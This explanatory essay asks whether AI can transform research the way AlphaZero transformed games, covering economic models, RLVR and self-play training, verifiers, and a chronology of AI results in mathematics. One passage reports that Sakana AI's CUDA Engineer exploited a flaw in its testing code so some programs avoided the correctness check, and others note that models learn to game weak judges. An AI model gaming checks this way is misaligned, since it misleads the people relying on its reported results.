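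Better search doesn't guarantee bolder research, either. Bazzichi and colleagues describe two 2025 papers in which the economist Joshua Gans models AI as a tool that fills in the gaps between known results. If the tool is only moderately good, it makes work in familiar areas easier, and scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel questions only when the tool is very good. In their own model, which adds competition between firms, Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with combining distant ideas. But it also helps rivals, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it. Under some conditions, as AI takes over more research tasks, firms first aim for more radical inventions and then, past a certain point, for safer ones.

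### Sharing knowledge and creating it

Cunningham's distinction between AI that shares knowledge and AI that creates it fits this framework. A knowledge-sharing model has, in effect, read about every point that people have already tried, so Cunningham expects it to be most useful to people early in their careers and to experts working outside their field. A user can get roughly what an expert would say by asking one question, and more questions about the same problem soon stop helping.

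A model that creates knowledge tries new ideas, so more computing on a single problem can keep helping. If the solution is useful enough, it may be worth having the model generate billions of words on it.

Cunningham uses a simple economy to show the difference between sharing existing knowledge and finding new knowledge. Suppose 100 people can produce a good, and the best recipe makes 10 units per worker while the second-best makes 8. The person with the best recipe hires everyone else at a wage of 8 units. Total output is 1,000, and the owner makes a profit of 198 from their work. If AI gives everybody the best recipe, output is still 1,000, but the profit disappears and people share the output equally. If AI finds a recipe that makes 12 units per worker, output rises to 1,200. Sharing the old recipe doesn't raise output because its owner could already apply it to everyone's work by hiring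 them. When people can use knowledge only in their own work, as with a nurse's skill in reading symptoms, sharing it raises output too.

An AI can create knowledge and still act like extra workers, rather than transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games. On Kortum's random landscape, a program that tries a billion designs will create knowledge, and more compute will keep improving its best result, with diminishing returns. A very large human workforce could do the same.

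Cunningham's more speculative idea is that the world's billions of practical problems may come down to a few dozen deep ones, which would make AI's discoveries spread further. Computer scientists can already rewrite a very large class of problems as a single logic puzzle called 3-SAT, so a better method for solving it would help with all of them. If most problems are like this, an AI company could use an enormous amount of compute on one deep problem and then solve ordinary ones with little compute. Progress might then jump in many fields at once. The idea is attractive for algorithms and statistics but less so for questions of fact. Cunningham notes that progress on those stops once someone has gathered all the documented facts.

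### More AI researchers, or more capable ones?

In the simple idea production function, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

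Suppose an AI company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 2,000. If AI's capability improves but its efficiency doesn't, the AI still does the work of 2,000 researchers, spread over more tasks. Total research can't exceed what 3,000 people would do, even if AI learns to do almost everything.

If efficiency improves without capability, the tasks that only people can do become the limit. With an unlimited number of AI researchers,

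greatest possible research = human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research can rise at most 5.9-fold, and if it can do 90 per cent, about 370-fold. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the second figure would be only 27.

Tadepalli then asks when progress in AI software could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and people. Two conditions must both hold:

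efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β.

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) per cent. As before, λ is the gain from more research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In plain terms, each doubling of all the research done so far must more than double both the efficiency of AI and the greatest possible research in the formula above.

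Tadepalli estimates efficiency by comparing how fast the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls (about 2.5-fold a year) with how fast the research workforce grows (about 2.4-fold a year). At these rates, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which only just meets the condition.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. A little under half of this progress comes from better software and the rest from more compute. On these figures, each doubling of research raises the human limit about 11-fold, far more than the condition requires.

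All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values.

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | AI progress keeps accelerating |
| Capability only | 37% | Progress slows because there are too few AI researchers |
| Efficiency only | 7% | Progress slows because some tasks still need people |
| Neither | 7% | Progress slows for both reasons |

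Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are noisy, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. This omission probably makes an explosion look easier than it is.

Tadepalli's model only partly captures the idea that AI could transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games. In the model, AI becomes more capable by learning to do more of the tasks that people already do. If AI became better than anyone at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as a rise in efficiency, as though the company had hired more people to choose them. Within each task, enough ordinary workers can still replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an intelligence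 explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which other forecasters take seriously.

### Is there room above human performance?

AI has no advantage where there is no structure to find, or where nobody can find it. If a coin randomly comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, the best possible forecaster is right 60 per cent of the time, and anyone who has noticed the bias can match that by always guessing heads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 post on Noahpinion, think many important tasks are like this. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because chance plays such a large part in deciding them.

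Chaotic systems have a similar limit even when they follow exact laws. If a small error in measuring today's conditions doubles every day, instruments 1,000 times as precise extend a forecast by only ten days. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments can't do better once the error is larger than the effect being predicted.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper limit. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into general knowledge. Making a system more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks individual people are not quite at the limit. Machines will also be faster and have better memories, but people can get most of those benefits from tools such as computers and databases.

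AlphaZero shows a gap in this argument. It was a poor learner by Chollet's measure, since it needed far more games than any grandmaster has played, but it could produce all of them by playing against itself. Learning little from each example is a serious constraint in fields where examples are scarce or expensive, but matters much less where a computer can generate millions of them.

The blogger Alex Towell makes a different objection to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, arguing that people can be close to the limit only on the kinds of problem that human brains evolved to handle. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but consider only about seven at once. Towell says people therefore miss patterns that appear only when many variables are considered together, and offers AlphaFold as proof that such patterns exist.

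For example, suppose a drug works only in patients who have an odd number of three particular genes switched on, and each gene is on in half of patients. Anyone who studies just one or two of these genes will find that the drug works half the time, whether those genes are on or off, so they would have to study all three together to find the rule. With 500 candidate genes, a computer can check all 20.7 million groups of three. But if the rule involved ten genes, there would be more than 10^20 possible groups, too many for any AI to check one by one. It would need some regularity that led it to the right group.

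AlphaFold therefore doesn't clearly support either Chollet or Towell. Chollet can call it another tool that people built to extend their own minds. Towell can answer that nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions, so people are no longer doing the part that matters. Whether it counts as a "tool" matters little for the pace of discovery. If people with AlphaFold can solve problems that any number of people without it could not, AI has changed what research can find.

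Noah Smith is somewhere in between. He shares Chollet's suspicion about tasks such as judgement and intuition, but he thinks nature may also follow "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to understand or explain but simple enough for AI to use. Human language may be an example. Linguists never found a short set of rules that produces natural conversation, yet language models converse fluently. In line with the extra-worker view, Smith also argues that AI could transform the economy without being cleverer than people, because companies can make more copies of it whenever they build more data centres.

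Nobody can be sure beforehand which fields have useful structure. Infinitely many curves pass through the three points in the alloy example, and the researcher found the minimum in four trials only because the true curve was quadratic. Towell cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method is best for every possible problem. A method that exploits one kind of pattern must do worse on some problems without it. The real world contains only some of the possible problems, so AI can still be better than people at most of those that matter. But past successes are a biased guide, because scientists hear much more about the fields where a hidden pattern turned up than about those where a search for one failed. Still, testing for structure often takes little work. If the fourth alloy trial had missed its predicted cost, the researcher would have known at once that the curve was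 wrong.

### Could enough people find the same structure?

Even where structure exists, people may find it without AI. Once one person notices that the costs follow a quadratic, everyone else can use the curve. Suppose a scientist has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of spotting the pattern behind a problem. Ten thousand scientists working independently would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If AI sees the pattern at once, it has done about 10,000 researcher-years of work on that problem. That is a huge gain, but it is still equivalent to adding workers. On a random landscape, the same AI might be worth no more than one person who works quickly.

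The conversion breaks down when any one person has practically no chance of having an idea, which could happen if the idea depends on knowing several fields well. With 1,000 fields of research there are 499,500 pairs, so covering every pair would take about half a million scientists who had each mastered two fields. Covering every combination of three would take about 166 million scientists who had each mastered three. In an earlier post, Noahpinion noted that one AI system can be an expert in every subject at once, so it could look for all of these connections. These figures greatly overstate the human disadvantage because scientists can talk to colleagues in other fields, but someone has to suspect a connection before they know whom to ask.

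A large group of people has an advantage over copies of one AI system because its members have different training and make different mistakes. The copies may all overlook the same thing. Cunningham and Shetty assume this in their apple-picking model, and it happened with the superhuman Go programs. Developers can make copies differ by training them on different data or telling them to try unusual approaches, but nobody yet knows how much of a human research community's variety these methods can reproduce.

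## Can AlphaZero's method work outside games?

AlphaZero could learn without human games because it had exact rules, quick trials and an opponent as strong as itself. Few problems outside games offer all three. Since 2017 researchers have reused whichever parts of the method a problem allowed, usually by combining them with a large language model that has already learned from human text.

### Rewards that a computer can check

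The verifier is the part of AlphaZero's method that has spread furthest. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes out its reasoning and answers a question, and a program compares its answer with the known one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the model can arrive at methods that no human rater would have suggested.

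The model usually tries each question several times. A common training rule, given by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, then scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model gets two attempts out of eight right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

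*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the models that made this training central. DeepSeek also applied it directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's share of right answers on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

Like AlphaZero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) learns from its own attempts, which a verifier checks, but it has no opponent. People have to write the questions and supply the answers, and the questions don't get harder as the model improves.

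### A proof checker as referee

AlphaProof keeps more of AlphaZero's method. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call it "AlphaZero-inspired" in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The system works in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A network suggests the next step and estimates how promising the position is, a search explores the possibilities, and Lean replaces the rules of the game.

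AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, so AlphaProof needed a very wide range of theorems instead. According to Nature Asia (2025), DeepMind built a training set of about 80 million Lean statements by automatically translating mathematical statements. A mistranslated statement can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the Lean version as written.

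AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as silver-medal standard. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, says the result depended partly on the choice of problems. The geometry program needed only 19 seconds for its problem, while the two problems the systems failed to solve were both in combinatorics. Sanderson thinks the systems would have won gold if the exam had included more geometry.

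A year later DeepMind tackled the Olympiad in ordinary language, without Lean. Patel, who hosts the podcast, adds that DeepSeek has trained one model to check written proofs and another to check the first model's work. Sanderson still sees an advantage in formal proof. If AI produces ten papers a day and one in a hundred contains an error, mathematicians can't tell which are worth their time. With Lean, a program could extend the library of known mathematics for ten years unsupervised. Its theorems would all be correct, though many might be uninteresting.

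### Searching for one good solution

AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, starts with a program and a way to score it. A language model proposes changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve keeps AlphaZero's search and verifier but not its learning, since the language model does not change during the run.

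Cunningham quotes the AlphaEvolve developers' list of results inside Google, which includes a simpler circuit for the company's AI chips and faster training for the language model that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which DeepMind estimates recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. Programmers with the same scoring function and enough time might have found these improvements too, so the results are reasonably consistent with AI acting like extra workers.

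TTT-Discover, published in January 2026, retrains a language model on its own attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover's training therefore leans towards an approach that usually scores 40 but reaches 95 once in a hundred tries over one that always scores 70. In a contest to speed up small programs for AI chips, it produced code up to twice as fast as the previous best. It also set records on two mathematical problems and a task in cell biology.

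The software that organises a model's attempts can matter as much as the model. Cunningham notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a program 190-fold with the company's standard software and 427-fold with an experimental version of that software.

### Models that set their own tasks

AlphaZero played against itself, which kept the games at the right level. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by having one language model both set and solve tasks. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two.

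When the model sets a task, its reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all succeed or all fail. A task solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one solved in seven gives 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model can solve but usually fails.

Zhao and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) this way. Their average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. But "zero" refers only to the practice tasks, since both models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights.

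Setting tasks also has a weakness that self-play in Go doesn't, because a task-setter can make a problem harder by making it messier, while a Go opponent can become harder to beat only by playing better. Bailey, Wen and colleagues saw this in long training runs in Lean (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). Theorems with long conclusions strung together with "or" came to make up over 80 per cent of the task-setter's problems, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original set. The solver got more problems to learn from but made less progress on the ones the researchers cared about.

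To fix this, Bailey and colleagues showed the task-setter a problem that the solver had failed and asked for an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. They ran this on 3,323 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, and after 200 rounds it had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts each. That comparison favours the small model because it had about 1,600 tries at each problem during training. In a fairer comparison, the method's projected final solve rate was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model.

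The guide also depended on human taste. The researchers read through problems from a trial run and rewrote the guide's instructions whenever they found a flaw. Self-play needs a task-setter that improves, or the solver runs out of problems to learn from. When Bailey and colleagues froze their task-setter, the solver soon mastered every problem the task-setter produced. AlphaProof's developers had likewise frozen the Gemini model that wrote its practice problems.

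In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out when such a system could keep growing. They treat mathematics as a network with links between related theorems. If the network is well connected, a task-setter that wanders from theorem to theorem is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. The number of theorems is a poor measure of their value, and Chen and Li add a measure of diversity to discourage the artificial complexity that Bailey and colleagues saw.

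In SPADE, Liu and colleagues have the model act as a task-setter, writing whole training environments, such as a game with several turns, together with a hint. The task-setter's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it, so scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.5. The reward is zero if the task is impossible even with the hint or easy without it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points over eight tests. It worked well only when the task-setter drew on documents from a large collection of text. Without outside material, a model can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

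Among 2026 experiments, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to AlphaZero's blank start. It begins with two randomly initialised networks. One writes programs in a minimal computer language, and the other learns to predict their output. The reward favours programs whose output builds on what the second network has recently been learning. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have failed, because random output is the hardest to predict and teaches the network nothing.

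Cowsik and colleagues then tested the second network on real text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with more compute, about as fast as those of networks trained on real data. The first network had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. However, the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, so human data had a small part in the result.

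Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things a network learns from data. It learns general structure, such as repetition and nesting, which is found in many kinds of data, and it learns facts about the particular world the data came from. Self-play can teach the structure but not the facts, and they don't expect it to replace real data. This hardly matters in Go, because the rules contain every relevant fact. In biology, a network could learn a great deal about general patterns and still not learn what a given protein does.

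| System | Source of the tasks | Verifier | Search during training or solving | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Yes | Random weights |
| Typical RLVR | Questions from people | Known answers or software tests | Usually none | Human text |
| AlphaProof | Translated statements and AI-written variations | Lean | Yes | Human text and proofs |
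| AlphaEvolve | One problem from a person | Score from running a program | Yes | Human text, with no further training |
| TTT-Discover | One problem from a person | Score from running a program | Yes | Human text |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Running a program | None | Human text |
| Cowsik and colleagues | A second network | None needed, since the output is there to predict | None | Random weights |

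### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Most of these systems first learn from human text, so RLVR may only bring out abilities they already have. If so, it makes them more reliable workers, which is useful but not much like what AlphaZero did. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews the dispute and argues that RLVR can produce new abilities.

The best-known evidence that RLVR doesn't give models new abilities comes from Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better after RLVR when they had one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when they had dozens or hundreds. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 to 60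 per cent. That is a large improvement in practice, but the original model would still have a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries, so that it stops solving a few problems it used to solve occasionally.

The training rule gives a reason to expect this, since a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

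Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite result after training a small model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests this is possible because a model can earn rewards on simple steps and then combine them into solutions it could not have produced before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the hard one about 12 per cent of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it.

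Bailey and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of their problems. When the same model had easier related problems to practise on, it solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346, though it also had about twice as many attempts.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. Before training, AlphaZero's random network gave some probability to every legal move, so with extreme luck it could have played a perfect game, but nobody would say it already knew how to play. The useful question is how many attempts the original model would have needed to succeed. If a few hundred would have been enough, training saved some computing. If it would have needed more than anyone could ever run, training made something newly possible. Yue and colleagues' results mostly concern the first case, and the 20-step example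 is close to the second.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from measured consequences instead of human opinion, and they give AlphaProof as an example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more. They want future systems to learn continuously for months or years. When no single score captures the goal, they suggest combining several measurements and adjusting the mix according to the user's feedback. A system that helps someone get fitter might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

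Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to leave out even the 100,000 proofs. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company describes a "superlearner" that progresses from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Its investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pre-training, the stage at which language models learn from human text.

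The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body, is among the backers. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that six senior people had joined, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable had no product in June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, and it doesn't appear to have published research results since.

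Another supporter, the venture capital firm EQT Ventures, points out in *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that evolution produced intelligence without any earlier intelligence to copy. This shows that learning from experience alone can work. The example is less encouraging about speed, because evolution took billions of years and ran its trials across a whole planet at once.

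Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any AI system or simulator, so an AI has to keep updating what it knows. They call synthetic data, meaning training data that computers generate, "a big mistake". If they are right, much of AI's experience will have to come from the real world, where no laboratory can run experiments nearly as fast as AlphaZero played chess.

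### Work that is hard to practise

Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a field needs a good verifier and must also be "grindable", meaning that an AI can repeat the same task thousands of times. It's easy to check whether an online order went through, but a developer can't have a thousand copies of a model practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the site will block them. Building replicas of websites takes a lot of work. In programming, a developer can copy a project exactly and start hundreds of attempts from the same point, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did. Nobody can replay a business launch or a day on the stock market this way.

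AI companies are spending heavily to get round this. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered budgets of more than $1 billion a year for training environments. AI that writes its own environments could make them much cheaper. But an environment written by a model contains only what the model has already learned about customers or cells, so practising in it can't correct what the model has learned wrongly.

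Feedback on a mathematical idea can take longer than a career to arrive. In the eighteenth century Lagrange noticed that the symmetries of an equation are related to whether a formula can solve it. Abel later proved that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree. Galois, working on the same problem, found the ideas that became group theory, but the academy in Paris rejected his papers. Sanderson says mathematicians took about a century to agree on how valuable those ideas were. A proof checker would have given Abel's proof and a complete version of Galois's the same reward, although only Galois's opened a new field.

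Other work has no good score to train on. Sanderson observes that language models can tell a poor student essay from a good one, but not a good one from something people would want to read. Patel adds that they easily mistake a bad essay for a good one when it has all the surface features of good writing. A model trained to score well with such a judge will learn to produce those features.

Even a numerical score can fail to measure what people want. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some programs for AI chips up to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code, which let some of its programs avoid the check for correct results. AlphaZero never had this problem, because its only aim was to win under the rules of the game.

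The more attempts a system makes, the more false solutions a flawed verifier will accept. Suppose one attempt in a million solves a problem, and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 10,000. After a million attempts, the system would have about 100 false solutions and one real one. Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many of both. If the verifier were wrong only once in 100 million, nearly every accepted solution would be real. A field with weak verifiers may therefore gain more from improving them than from adding AI researchers.

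The table below gives rough judgements for a range of fields. Costs and delays vary a lot within each.

| Field | Quality of the verifier | Cost of a trial | Delay of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Exact | Tiny | Seconds |
| Formal proofs | Exact for correctness, none for interest | Small | Seconds to minutes |
| Proofs in ordinary language | Good but fallible | Small | Minutes, or weeks for expert review |
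| Faster algorithms | Good if the tests are thorough | Small | Seconds to hours |
| Everyday software | Partial, since tests miss code that is hard to maintain | Small | Minutes for tests, months for maintenance |
| Tasks on live websites | Good | Moderate, because sites block repeated attempts | Minutes |
| Training methods for AI | Good in small tests, less certain at full scale | Small to very large | Hours to months |
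| New materials | Good for properties that instruments can measure | Moderate to large | Days to weeks, or years for durability |
| New drugs | Good only in trials on patients | Very large | Years |
| New businesses | Clear but noisy | Large | Years |
| Essays | Poor | Small to write, larger to test on readers | Days |
| New mathematical concepts | None that experts agree on at first | Small | Up to a century |

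## Has AI brought a jump in mathematics and theory?

Formal proof is closer to a board game than any other kind of research is, because a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is valid and a failed attempt does no harm. If AI transforms any science as AlphaZero transformed games, mathematics is the most likely one. In the summer of 2025, the best AI systems were solving problems written for gifted teenagers. By November 2026, an AI system had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

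### From the Olympiad to old conjectures

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats this as the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and success on them didn't guarantee success in research.

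Many people then tried the models on the hundreds of open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online, and people were already working through it. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, though some of the solutions were years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that when AI first solved problems on the list, people suspected that nobody had seriously tried them or that the literature already contained something close to the answer.

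That explanation doesn't work for the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that do, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists the result among AI's significant autonomous contributions to research.

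AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The map that sends each point (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a Jacobian, a determinant that measures how the map stretches area near each point, of 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture said that some polynomial map can always undo a polynomial map whose Jacobian is a constant other than zero. A counterexample can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find, because a computer only has to multiply out the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place.

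The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge records two more refutations in late July, within a week of each other, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

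Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the price of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. A commenter in Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried, and said the failures included the Millennium problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

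### A Millennium problem, then 372 more

One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, five weeks after its ten results. Patel says it took 88 hours. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, notes that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean.

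Other mathematicians were close behind OpenAI. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the same problem. They were following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November they announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's.

Then on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined in *On mass-produced math*. The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Of the 372, 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

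Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about eleven times that for each problem on the list, or between $1,000 and $11,000. The work needed little human guidance. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the usual method as pasting in a problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down, adding a few words of encouragement and coming back in an hour or two.

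### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, theoretical computer science lost one of its standard assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns the logic puzzle 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of short conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods had cut that factor from 2 to about 1.3. Under the hypothesis, no method could bring it below some fixed number greater than 1.

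OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, with a Lean proof. Its AI had found a method whose average factor per variable falls towards 1 as the puzzles grow. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

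Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. Cunningham used 3-SAT to illustrate the idea that a few deep problems lie behind many practical ones, so the theorem looks like a chance to test that idea. But the theorem is about what happens as puzzles become very large, so it may not lead to a faster program for the puzzles engineers have today. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

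### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A known formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, proposing that all the points where it equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

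Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note on who did what. Alpöge writes that he decided to combine two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

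The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for an easier problem related to the hypothesis. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Checking for repeated zeros takes calculus, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude did it with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations from another branch of number theory. Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, and Alpöge expected that choice alone to astonish other mathematicians.

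His timeline begins with a related result in OpenAI's release of 6 October and ends 41 days later.

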